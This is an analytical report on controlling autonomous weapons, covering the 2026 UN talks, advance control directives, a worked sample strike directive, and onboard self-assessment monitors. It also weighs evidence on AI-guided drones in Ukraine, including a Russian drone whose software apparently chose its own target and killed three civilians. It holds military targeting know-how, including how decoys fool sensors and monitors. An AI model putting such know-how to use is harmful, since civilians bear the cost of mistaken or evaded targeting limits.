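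The parties met again in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Early on 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to an AP report published by WFTV as *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

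Under the new mandate, the experts must develop an instrument rather than only hold more discussions. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that they will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had called for in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

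The decision sets no limit on how long an autonomous weapon may search, how large an area it may cover or what it may attack. Turkey has said the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty, and any party can block one. Willing states could write stricter rules outside the convention, but those rules would not bind the military powers that stayed out. Until states agree on firmer rules, a commander who wants a six-hour search must justify its length under Article 57 or the customary duty to take precautions.

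## Advance control directives: turning an assessment into limits on the mission

A forecast that a munition will attack the wrong object in one flight out of 200 holds only for a particular area, hour and amount of traffic. Unless someone turns those conditions into orders, the munition may search at a time or place the forecast doesn't cover. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes putting such orders in an advance control directive. Before the mission, a commander would record in it what the weapon may do, under which conditions, and who is accountable for the result.

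### The medical model

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, takes the idea from medicine. In the 1970s patients began writing advance care directives to refuse treatments, such as tube feeding, that they might later be too ill to refuse. Writing one lets a person think slowly and take advice before they are too ill to do either. A commander is in a similar position when a weapon will act too fast for anyone to follow, operate out of radio contact, or search for so long that an operator's attention wanders.

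Devitt acknowledges that medical directives have helped some groups, such as people with dementia, but that a lot of evidence suggests they make little difference to the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly, and patients and doctors rarely talk in enough depth to cover what later happens. Devitt replies that a weapon is simpler than a patient, because engineers can restrict it to a few actions and it will not change its mind as a patient might.

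That reply deals with obedience, but the problem in medicine is largely that it is hard to predict which instructions will suit the situation. Following a badly chosen instruction exactly does not make a munition safer. A doctor or relative at the bedside can also see that a directive doesn't fit, whereas nobody may be able to revise a munition's orders after launch. Finally, patients accept a risk to their own bodies, while a commander accepts one on behalf of strangers.

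Informed consent is a more useful lesson from medicine. A patient's advance directive is invalid if doctors misled the patient or left out something important. Devitt argues that, similarly, a commander who received only part of the relevant information cannot be fully responsible. The commander's signature on an advance control directive would therefore mean little if the commander had never seen the weapon's error rates.

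Devitt suggests that the directive include the weapon's vulnerabilities, the permitted terrain, weather and missions, the commander's attitude to risk, the recovery of damaged weapons and the records that investigators will need. It would also distinguish functions that the manufacturer designed from behaviour that the commander authorised. The commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. They would rehearse the mission in simulation at a speed people can follow, slowing down a defence that reacts in milliseconds and speeding up a search that lasts all day. Devitt leaves requirements such as error rates and maximum areas to each state.

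Armies usually give human subordinates looser orders than this. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) describe "mission command", in which leaders state their intent and an acceptable level of risk, and trust subordinates to adapt. Their chapter, *Meaningful Human Command*, shares its main title with Devitt's paper. They think the context determines whether machines can satisfy several of the principles of mission command. Devitt recalls the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. Because a munition can't depart from a failing plan as a human officer can, its directive needs stopping conditions broad enough to cover failures that nobody foresaw.

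### Australia's system of control

In 2019 Australia described a broader version of this idea to the UN's group of experts. Its "system of control" limits a weapon throughout its life. Sanders (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, counts nine stages, running from government strategy through testing and legal review to the rules of engagement and targeting directives for an operation. Evaluations after each use feed back into every stage.

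People at an early stage can rule out choices at a later one. Sanders gives the example of a control, set during programming or deployment, that prevents strikes where nobody can adequately judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Similarly, engineers who had never tested a munition over woodland could set its software to exclude woodland, so that staff could not draw a search box there.

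Sanders, a former legal officer in the Australian Army, supports the approach but says it still lacks standards. Australia had not specified what a weapon must achieve at each stage, or how people at later stages would enforce limits set earlier. Because so many people share control, each may also assume that someone else is responsible for legal compliance.

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) partly addresses this. A named Accountable Officer answers for each AI system at each stage of its life. That officer must document and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls, and communicate them before handing responsibility to another officer. A rule like this might have alerted Patriot's users in 2003 to its known classification errors. The US Directive requires training on a weapon's limitations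 but no such handover. The Australian policy contains no error rates, though, and a handover between senior officers doesn't guarantee that a launch crew hears about the limitations.

### Deveraux's checklist

Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the US Army War College, deals with the stage closest to launch. Deveraux argues that US policy covers the development of autonomous weapons well but gives commanders little help with when, where and how to use them. The proposed guidance has four parts:

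- **Certification:** planners and operators qualify on these weapons through training and simulated missions.
- **Authority:** policy states which level of command may release each weapon. A division might control those that fly deep into enemy territory, and a battalion some of the less controversial ones.
- **Restrictions:** policy forbids some uses outright, and staffs set further limits for each mission.
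- **Accountability:** units investigate unintended attacks and report them to a shared database, as the US military already does for aviation accidents.

The restrictions come closest to Devitt's directive. Staff would complete a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. They would also have to state why the situation calls for an autonomous weapon, for example because the enemy is jamming communications. This requirement is particularly useful because it should make planners compare the munition with a weapon whose target a person can confirm.

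Deveraux would regard the US requirement for appropriate human judgement as satisfied once a trained staff had planned a lawful attack. Much then depends on how well the staff answers the questions on the checklist. In one of Deveraux's examples, munitions locate command posts by searching for tents with heavy radio emissions. A staff could complete the whole checklist and still overlook that an aid agency's field hospital fits that description.

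### A sample directive

Suppose the Army wants to attack a radar truck with the munition from the invented approval file described earlier. In daylight tests over open farmland, with about one civilian vehicle per square kilometre, the munition wrongly attacked one civilian vehicle in 1,000. This version also has a radio link to an operator. The directive and the findings behind it are also invented.

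| Subject | Order | Finding behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Attack only inside a box 2.5 km by 2 km, west of the river | Analysts are 80 per cent sure the truck is there; a clinic stands 600 m east of the box |
| Duration | Attack only between 5.40 and 6.05 a.m. | Testers worked in daylight; drone pictures show about five civilian vehicles in the box until 6.30, then about 20 |
| Target profile | Two of the three approved models of radar truck, with the antenna raised | The enemy unit has only these two models; the third resembles a local grain lorry |
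| Number of attacks | One munition, one attack; a second launch needs a new directive | Intelligence reports one truck |
| Stop if | Four or more vehicles are in view, a person is within 50 m of the target, visibility falls below 3 km, position error may exceed 150 m, or the operator cancels | Testers measured the error rate only in light traffic and clear air; staff set the distances using the warhead's effects and the position of the clinic |
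| Radio link lost | Continue for two minutes, then disarm and land in the fallow field to the north | Hills interrupt the link for up to 90 seconds; the assessment assumes that an operator can cancel |
| Responsibility | The brigade commander authorises the attack; a named intelligence officer answers for the traffic count, and a named engineer for the software version | Each officer has seen and signed the findings in their own field |

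With five civilian vehicles in the box, the chance of a wrong attack is 1 − 0.999⁵, or 0.5 per cent, if the munition's errors are independent. The directive is meant to keep the mission within the conditions that produced this figure. Listing each finding beside the order based on it also helps the staff see which order to change when a finding changes. If farm workers start arriving at 5.30, the permitted hours are no longer justified, even though the munition has not changed.

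### The boundary and the clock

The area order applies to the object the munition attacks, because keeping only the munition inside the box would not stop it from diving at a vehicle just outside. If the munition's estimate of its position may be off by 150 metres, the software must set its own boundary 150 metres inside the real one. The munition can then attack within an area of 2.2 by 1.7 kilometres, or three quarters of the box.

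A commander might also want the munition itself to stay inside the box, perhaps to keep it away from friendly aircraft. If the munition flies at 100 metres per second and needs three seconds to turn, the margin grows to 450 metres. The software could then let it fly over only 1.6 by 1.1 kilometres, about a third of the box. A fast munition may therefore be unable to search a small area properly.

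If the position is right, the boundary protects the clinic from being mistaken for a target, but it doesn't protect a lorry driver inside the box. Shrinking the box reduces the number of vehicles the munition encounters, but not the chance of misidentifying each one.

The time limit is easier to enforce, because the munition carries a clock that the enemy can't easily interfere with. The directive gives clock times because a 25-minute limit would start at launch, while the traffic finding starts to go out of date when the drone takes its pictures. If the launch were 40 minutes late, a 25-minute limit would let the munition fly until 6.45, 15 minutes after the heavier traffic begins.

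Even an exact time limit guards only against slow changes. Daylight, the weather and the farm workers' routine are fairly predictable over 25 minutes. But a lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour crosses the box in two and a half minutes, so the vehicles in the box could change completely ten times during the attack period. The time limit would not have protected the convoy in the earlier valley example if it had arrived during those 25 minutes.

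### The target profile and the number of attacks

The target profile limits which labels the munition may act on, but it does not ensure that those labels are correct. Devitt gives the example of a ground robot whose sensor reports 95 per cent confidence that it has found an enemy truck. A commander might reasonably believe this in ordinary light and among familiar objects. In fog, however, the software may be classifying every vehicle as a truck, and the enemy may have put out cardboard wheels to fool it.

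Deveraux suggests that policy could forbid attacks on wheeled military vehicles that resemble civilian ones, and elsewhere gives air-defence systems as an example of targets that are easy to distinguish. A radar truck belongs to both groups. It is distinctive to a receiver that picks up its transmissions, but much less so to a camera that records only its outline. A limit on target types should therefore specify the sensor as well as the target.

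The directive could require a radar signal as well as a visual match. Suppose the receiver wrongly links a radar signal to one civilian vehicle in 50. If its errors were independent of the camera's, requiring both would cut the error rate from one in 1,000 to one in 50,000. But if the truck transmits only half the time, the munition will miss it about half the time. Devitt warns that combining sensors works only if their evidence is independent, and that an enemy may plant false evidence for several sensors at once. Here, a plywood truck with a cheap transmitter would fool both sensors.

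The limit of one attack is reliable for a single munition because the munition destroys itself, but it would be less reliable for a group. If the force launched four munitions and the first destroyed the truck, the other three would go on searching a box that no longer held a correct target. They could receive word of the hit over a radio link, but not if the enemy was jamming it. Launching them one at a time, with a check after each attack, takes longer but avoids this problem.

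### Stopping conditions and a lost link

A stopping condition works only if the munition can detect that it applies. The rule about people relies on a detector, and the light at 5.40 a.m. may still be too poor for it, just as simulated dusk was too dark for the search-and-rescue detectors. A separate light sensor could stop the attack whenever the light was below the level in the tests, regardless of the detector's output.

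The rule about traffic can fail in a different way, by stopping the munition when traffic is normal. Suppose the camera covers one square kilometre at a time and vehicles are scattered at random, averaging one per square kilometre. Four or more will be in view about 2 per cent of the time. If the munition gets a fresh view every minute for 25 minutes, it has about a 40 per cent chance of stopping in normal traffic. A commander might accept that for the sake of a convoy, or raise the limit to six vehicles and accept a little more risk.

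How the munition should behave when it loses its link depends on the assumptions behind the assessment. In the valley example, having an operator who could usually cancel the attack in time reduced the risk to a convoy to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be. An assessment that relies on this reduction no longer holds once the link is lost, so the munition should stop. The sample directive allows two minutes' grace so that the munition isn't lost every time a hill blocks the link, but the operator might send an order to cancel during that time, and it would not arrive.

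If a munition must stop when it loses communications, the enemy can exploit that rule by jamming every munition until it lands. Deveraux notes that US policy already puts an extra burden on units that want autonomous weapons because communications are poor. If the munition is instead allowed to continue, the staff should calculate the risk as if nobody could cancel the attack, and the commander should accept that higher risk before launch.

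### Mission plans that software can enforce

A commander's written limits constrain a weapon only if somebody enters them into it correctly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining the order and the software settings in a single document. A planner writes an ordinary operation order and pairs its paragraphs with programmable clauses. Each clause gives a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice the system must send. The responsible officer's approval of the plan also puts the clauses into effect.

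One example is a fictional rescue drone in the mountains. Before launch, it receives four clauses that run on a separate chip. The chip checks each manoeuvre against the clauses and blocks any that falls outside them, with or without a radio link. When the link returns, the drone sends back a record of these decisions and receives any order withdrawing its authority. If the link stays down, its authority ends at the limits set in the plan.

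Putting the limits on a separate chip is a good idea for a munition because engineers could retrain the recognition software without accidentally altering the boundary or the clock. Blycha and colleagues would also register the exact version of an AI system and withdraw its authority if it learned something new without permission. This would address the problem that test results apply only to the version tested.

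Some orders in the sample directive would translate well into machine rules. "No attack after 6.05" needs only a clock, and "no attack outside the box" needs coordinates. But "attack only these two models" becomes "attack only objects that the software labels as these two models", so the chip would allow an attack on a lorry that the software had mislabelled as one of them. Blycha and colleagues would also have the system refuse intelligence or sensor data that had changed since registration or had no verified source. This check would detect a picture that had been tampered with, but it would not detect that a genuine picture showed a decoy.

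### Software that revises its own forecast

Fixed limits cannot cover every situation, so some engineers want a machine to estimate its own chance of success. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations (2024)* describes a score that a robot calculates by comparing the outcomes it predicts with a standard the user sets. The score runs from −1, meaning the robot is certain to fall far short of the standard, to 1, meaning it is certain to do far better than required. Users can set separate standards for different outcomes. A munition would need separate standards because it could score well on destroying the radar truck but poorly on leaving lorries alone.

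A score calculated before launch can become outdated, just as a planner's assessment can. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) addresses this with an algorithm that revises the estimate during the task. Before starting, the robot simulates the task, stores the observations it predicts for each step and reports its confidence. It then compares each real observation with the prediction. If an observation is surprising enough, the robot simulates the rest of the task again and reports a new confidence figure.

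The algorithm measures surprise by adding up the probabilities of all outcomes less likely than the one the robot observed. A lower total means greater surprise, and Conlon and colleagues triggered a new assessment when the total fell below 0.05.

The same calculation works for the traffic in the sample mission. With an average of one vehicle in view, the chances are:

| Vehicles in view | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
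|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

If the munition detects two vehicles, the less likely outcomes (three vehicles, or four or more) have a total probability of 0.08, so nothing happens. If it detects three, the total is 0.02, which triggers a new assessment. Normal traffic would trigger at least one new assessment in 88 per cent of flights with 25 independent views. That would be far too often for a rule that ended the mission, but it is harmless if the munition only recalculates the risk. The directive could then be "disarm if the estimated chance of a wrong attack exceeds 1 per cent". At the tested error rate, this would allow up to ten civilian vehicles, so the munition would not disarm just because three or four happened to be close together.

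Conlon and colleagues tested their algorithm in simulation, with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A robot on a 50-by-50 grid had to deliver cargo to one of three places while avoiding craters that damaged it and dust that disturbed its sensors and movement. It could see ten squares in every direction. In half the trials its map stayed accurate, and in the other half the researchers moved the obstacles at the tenth step without updating the map. The robot chose its destination at random, by one assessment at the start, or by an assessment that it revised when it observed something unexpected. The researchers ran each method 100 times in each setting.

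With an accurate map, both kinds of assessment led to more deliveries than random choice, and revising the assessment made no difference. When the obstacles moved, the robot that revised its assessment did better than with a single assessment or random choice. If revising made no difference, an advantage this large over the single assessment would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 experiments. In a second experiment, the researchers added and removed obstacles twice during each trip, and the robot's confidence fell when they added obstacles and rose when they removed them.

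These results support reassessing a mission while it is under way, but the simulation was easier for the robot than a real mission would be. The robot's model of movement was identical to the simulation's, so it was wrong only about where the obstacles were. The researchers had also told it to watch for craters and dust, the two things that mattered. A munition over real farmland would have an imperfect model of everything, including its own recognition software.

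### What such a monitor cannot notice

*A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment (2022)* makes the general point that a robot's trust in itself is useful only if it reflects how well its models, data and assumptions fit the task. A monitor that shares those assumptions may fail along with the system it monitors.

If the light fades and the munition stops detecting vehicles, the monitor receives a count of zero. This is one of the two most likely counts, so the monitor does not flag it as unusual. Confidence might even rise, because an empty road looks safer than a busy one.

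Misidentification can also look normal to the monitor. The munition is searching for a radar truck where analysts expect one, so if it mislabels a lorry as the truck, the observation matches the prediction, and a good decoy exploits this. The monitor would be more likely to react to a real radar truck in an unexpected place than to a lorry or decoy mistaken for one in the expected place.

A monitor also misses changes in anything its designers left out. One that counts vehicles will not detect that they are now carrying families, or that the soldiers beside a truck have surrendered. More sensors would help with some of this. Checks on measurable conditions, such as light level or viewing angle, seem more promising than relying on the recognition software's confidence scores, because they can show that the munition is operating outside the conditions it was tested in even when the software's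 output looks normal.

### Limits in trials and limits on paper

The area limit with the clearest combat record came from the weapon's hardware. Deveraux describes Sense and Destroy Armor, an artillery shell the US Army used in Iraq in 2003. Each shell released two submunitions on parachutes. Each submunition scanned a circle about 150 metres across as it fell, then fired down at any vehicle it identified. The shells destroyed nearly 50 enemy vehicles.

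That circle covers about 0.018 square kilometres. In the traffic of the sample mission, it would contain a civilian vehicle about once in 57 shots. The number of enemy vehicles destroyed doesn't show how often the submunitions attacked something else, but they had few chances to do so. The submunitions needed no software to keep them inside the circle, because they could only fall.

Weapons that search large areas have much less of a record. The US Navy's Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s flew towards a ship beyond the horizon and then searched for it by radar, but the Navy never fired one at an enemy. LOCAAS was tested successfully but never entered service. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense quoted by Deveraux, attributes this to Pentagon leaders' fear of unintended attacks, particularly as the search area or mission length grew. They could have ordered small search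 areas and short flights, so perhaps they doubted that such limits would be enough, or thought a tightly restricted munition wasn't worth its price. Deveraux also blames the high cost of autonomous weapons at the time.

The radio link worked in a LOCAAS test flight, but the cap on wrong attacks has worked only in a simulation and a small-scale experiment. Conlon and colleagues had not tried their algorithm on a real robot when they published it. Blycha and colleagues still plan to simulate their system, and they leave its use in lethal weapons to a later paper. Devitt reports no trial of an advance control directive, and Deveraux applies the four-part framework to hypothetical missions.

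Some of the missing trials would be fairly simple. Testers could fly an unarmed munition towards its boundary while jamming its position signals, and count how often it marked a target on the wrong side. As in the earlier trials with civilian vehicles, 300 independent runs without an error would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1 per cent. Testing the whole directive would take more effort. One group of staffs could plan missions with it and another without it. The organisers could then change the traffic, delay the launch or cut the link. Comparing the number of wrong attacks in each group would show whether the directive improved the missions.

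## Drones in Ukraine: assessment by combat results

Devitt and Deveraux propose written limits that no force is known to have tried in combat. Ukraine and Russia instead send new guidance software to the front early, see what it hits and change it, often within weeks. This produces far more evidence than a test range could, but most of it is about hits.

### Who picks the target

In most drones with AI guidance, a person picks the target and the software finishes the attack. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays a Business Insider report from August 2026, describes this "target lock". The operator finds a vehicle through the drone's camera and marks it. The software then tracks the vehicle and steers towards it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who now analyses lessons for a Ukrainian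 drone regiment, says operators often lose the signal before impact. The Hornet, a US-developed attack drone, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can break the connection even without jamming.

Under the US Directive, a drone used this way would count as semi-autonomous. The operator has seen the target, and the situation has little time to change. If the drone locks on 500 metres from the target and flies at 100 kilometres an hour, it arrives 18 seconds later, whereas the munition in the valley example searched for six hours.

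Target lock has spread quickly. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly two million drones built, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews. A defence source told Janes (2026), a military publisher, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and most of their strikes used AI guidance.

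The share of steps that software performs does not reliably show who selects the target. *One click from operator* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) describes an interceptor that automated 95 per cent of an engagement with a Russian Shahed attack drone. But the operator's part of such an engagement can include selecting the target, which matters more to a pre-mission assessment than all the other steps.

There is much less evidence of drones that search an area and pick their own targets. In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a test from two years earlier. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*, citing New Scientist, reports that a unit sent ten quadcopters three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut, and that the drones then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which software looked for targets and attacked them. The drones had no radio link and sent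 no video. People flew other drones over the area afterwards and concluded that the ten had hit a truck and a couple of soldiers.

Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology but did not oversee the test, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. The public account is therefore a supplier's second-hand description of attacks that nobody watched. It may well be true, but it is weak evidence of how well the software chose targets.

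The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is firmer. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small Russian drone that resembles a model aeroplane, exploded near a petrol station and killed three civilians. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, cites Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who say people programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, where its software chose the exact target, most likely a propane tank. The drone carried a small Nvidia computer and had no antenna. The computer's memory was unencrypted, so the investigators could see the terrain pictures the drone used to navigate and code showing what it was trained to attack.

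Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* rightly points out that a missing antenna would not prove much on its own, because a drone can also follow a preset route. The code is the important evidence, but the public has only Ukrainian officials' description of it. Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs, but Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) notes that reporters took those photographs inside two other drones. Even if the investigators are right about everything, the software had a narrower choice than LOCAAS would have had, because people had already chosen the site.

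It is unclear how common such drones are. Ukrainian officials told reporters that Russia had been testing them in Zaporizhzhia since May. But three days before the fatal strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser on military technology, wrote that Russia was using them there "en masse", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026).

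Ukraine has tested similar weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Zelensky dismissed as defence minister in the summer of 2026, said Ukraine had used a drone that picks its own targets, with no radio link, in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea. The drone was not in mass production (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). Fedorov had made a similar claim in May 2025 about small drones released from a larger "mother drone", saying that AI "independently identifies and selects targets" (The Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine's AI-powered 'mother drone' sees first combat use, minister says*). Days later, the Institute for the Study of War judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that drones with machine vision could not yet distinguish targets independently. Fedorov's 2025 announcement may have described the drones' intended abilities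 more accurately than their actual ones.

Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without a person, and Small Wars Journal reports a ban on using AI in the final stage of an interception. Target lock uses AI to steer a drone in that stage, so the ban presumably applies to the decision to attack rather than to steering. The Crimean tests are hard to reconcile with the ban under either interpretation, unless the government exempted them.

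### Choosing a drone

A unit deciding which drone to send is doing weaponeering, mostly without manuals. If it wants to stop a supply lorry 20 kilometres behind the Russian front line, jamming may rule out an ordinary radio-controlled drone. In The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, a pilot who hit what looked like a tank at about that distance says the strike would have been impossible without AI guidance.

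The unit could also use a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy can't jam. A person controls the drone until impact, so the unit would not have to trust targeting software. Bohdan, a pilot whose battalion tried AI targeting, expected fibre-optic drones to become more common. He told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles moving over uneven ground.

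For targets further away, units choose drones like the Hornet. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, gives this class a range of 30 to 200 kilometres and a price in the thousands of dollars. CSIS reports that recognition software locks on at about one kilometre on average in combat and up to two in ideal conditions, and that fog, rain, snow and darkness can make ordinary and infrared cameras much less effective. Guidance that works well on a clear afternoon may therefore be of little use in an attack at night in fog.

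The price of an attack depends on how many drones it takes. CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation raises the chance of success from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent, so that one or two drones can achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. The weaponeering formula gives a similar answer. If each drone has a 15 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.85⁸, or 73 per cent, about the same as for a single drone at 75 per cent. On these figures, guidance saves money as long as a guided drone costs less than about eight ordinary ones. The saving could be larger under heavy jamming, because all eight ordinary drones may fail for the same reason.

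A drone that needs no pilot close to the front keeps its operator safer, an advantage that its hit rate doesn't measure. RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield* (2025) describes Rubicon, a Russian unit formed to find and attack Ukrainian drone operators.

Soldiers can also order some weapons themselves from an online shop that Fedorov promoted. This lets a unit act quickly on what neighbouring units say about a drone. Makers whose drones disappoint presumably lose orders. The Pentagon also plans to choose which systems to expand partly by how they perform in combat.

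### Updates in place of long trials

The experience of the American company Skydio shows why Ukrainian units value feedback from the front. Skydio designed its X2 reconnaissance drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little jamming. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jamming cut its communications. Skydio staff then made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024, and the company's next drone could resist jamming and navigate without satellite signals. More testing against the original requirements would not have fixed the X2, because those requirements were out of date.

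Ukrainian developers design their software to allow this kind of correction. According to CSIS, they train small models on small sets of images, so the models run on cheap chips and can be retrained quickly. Companies collect images from their own combat missions and from social media, and the military lets some of them train on its data. ZIR, which makes a drone guidance kit, also asks new pilots what gave them trouble and changes the product in response.

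Administrators have shortened the other steps. Developers don't have to wait months for permission to test, according to the head of Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster (Kohanets, 2025, *Ukraine’s Brave1 Program Attracts 45 Foreign Firms*). Learning to use a drone's autonomous features can take between 30 minutes and a day. This helps an army short of pilots, but it leaves little time to teach them the circumstances in which the software fails, a gap that Patriot training also had.

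Ukraine still uses test ranges, mainly to decide what to buy. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a September 2026 trial involving seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company passed if it hit the vehicle in two of three attempts, and six of the seven did.

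The trial is good evidence that guidance can now hit moving vehicles, which Bohdan had complained it could not do. It is weaker evidence about any one product. If *h* is the chance of a hit, the chance of at least two hits in three attempts is 3*h*² − 2*h*³, so a drone that hits half the time passes half the time. That may be good enough for a quick filter before combat use. However, the ministry's account mentions no civilian vehicles or decoys on the range, and if the target was the only vehicle there, the trial could not test whether a drone would attack the wrong one.

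Frequent updates also leave each version with a shorter combat record, because a unit can't simply count an old version's missions as evidence about a retrained one. The unit would notice a lower hit rate within days, but the next update might arrive before it noticed that the current version had started confusing ambulances with army vans.

### The published success rates

The best-known figures come from CSIS. A Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones puts the Hornet's success rate above 80 per cent, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

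| Figure | Source | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20% without autonomous navigation, 70–80% with it | CSIS, from interviews and other research | Engaging the target, though forces may expect only a "reasonable radius" |
| Above 80% for the Hornet | Russian Telegram channel | Unclear |
| Six of seven companies passed | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine | At least two hits in three attempts |
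| Tenfold rise in successful AI-guided strikes during 2026 | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine | Unclear |

None of these figures comes from a controlled comparison in combat. CSIS's figures are round estimates, and the officials and manufacturers it interviewed knew the drones well but also had reasons to favour them. CSIS describes the gain as three to four times, which fits a rise from 20 per cent to 70 or 80. From 10 per cent, it would be seven or eight times. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the success rate of ordinary drones, which varies with the pilot and the jamming.

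The comparison is even harder if a guided drone succeeds by exploding within a "reasonable radius" of a vehicle while a piloted one has to hit a particular part of it, because some of the improvement then comes from the easier standard. Units may also send the two kinds of drone on different missions. A brigade could learn more by alternating them against similar targets for a month and counting every launch.

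The Telegram channel has no obvious reason to exaggerate a Ukrainian weapon's performance, but it might want to alarm Russian commanders into improving their defences. Russian observers may also never learn of drones that crashed on the way. The ministry reported a tenfold rise in the number of successes, which could come entirely from ten times as many launches.

Despite these weaknesses, terminal guidance probably helps, though how much is uncertain. Without it, a drone that loses its link would miss, and pilots, manufacturers and at least one Russian channel all report good results.

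### Attacks that nobody sees

If the Hornet's success rate is 80 per cent and Ukraine launched 10,000 in three months, about 2,000 failed. Some will have crashed or failed to explode, and Russian defences will have shot others down. The published figures don't show how many, if any, hit something other than the intended target.

Units record hits far more easily than attacks on the wrong target. A pilot who has marked a fuel lorry knows where to look for the wreck, and another drone can film it. But the video link often fails just before impact, so if the tracker slips from the lorry to a passing car, the pilot may only see the picture freeze. The unit may then record a miss. Even manufacturers can't always tell what was hit. In 2024 the head of a company that had delivered more than 10,000 guidance units told The Christian Science Monitor that jamming around valuable targets sometimes prevented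 visual confirmation. He was certain of three destroyed tanks and many strikes on supplies.

An invented example shows how much this can distort the record. Of 1,000 drones, 700 hit the right target, 30 hit a wrong object and 270 hit nothing. The unit confirms 90 per cent of the correct hits but only 10 per cent of the wrong ones, so its log contains 630 correct hits and three wrong ones. Wrong hits are then one in 211 of the recorded hits, but about one in 24 of the actual hits.

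Outsiders see even less. RSIS cites 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026 that analysts had assessed, while Janes's source put Hornet use over the following months at more than 3,000 a month. The two figures cover different months and types of target, so they can't be combined into a success rate, but the gap between them suggests that most flights leave no public trace.

There appear to be no publicly documented cases of a drone with target lock switching away from the object its operator had marked and striking civilians or friendly troops, or of a searching drone leaving its assigned area. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops, but gives no example. Because there are so few records of what else drones hit, the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence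 that mistaken attacks are rare.

The problem is clearest in the 2024 test. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tyson, 2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." If one of the ten drones had attacked a resident or a Ukrainian soldier, the unit could have learned of it only from what was left on the ground.

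The deaths in Zaporizhzhia are hard to classify as a wrong attack, because the drone was apparently flying towards the petrol station its operators had chosen. The Insider reports that it exploded after failing to get round a nearby building. The immediate failure was in navigation, so better recognition of propane tanks would not have saved the people beside the wall. Correctly identifying the tanks also does not make a petrol station serving civilians a lawful target.

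Even an accurate and complete record of combat results soon goes out of date. Removing the Molniya's antenna made detectors that pick up drones' radio signals useless against it, as Beskrestnov warned residents. CSIS says each side can copy the other's hardware within weeks, and that recognition software needs constant new data as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys. A success rate from the spring may reflect software that units have since replaced and defences that Russia has since changed.

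### From the front line to a city

Fedorov argues first that this approach could save soldiers' lives. Ukraine has fewer troops than Russia, and he wants robots and drones to do the fighting wherever possible. A guidance kit that spends two years in trials can't help soldiers who are fighting now. Defenders of autonomous weapons also compare them with artillery shells and unguided bombs, which can't detect what they are about to hit. That comparison is fair when the alternative is a shell, but weaker when the unit could send a fibre-optic drone with a pilot watching.

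Analysts describe a zone along the front line, more than 18 miles wide, in which either army can kill anyone it finds, on foot or in a vehicle. Few civilians travel there, so most vehicles that a drone encounters are probably military. Some residents do stay in front-line towns, though, and a drone searching for people would have to tell them from soldiers.

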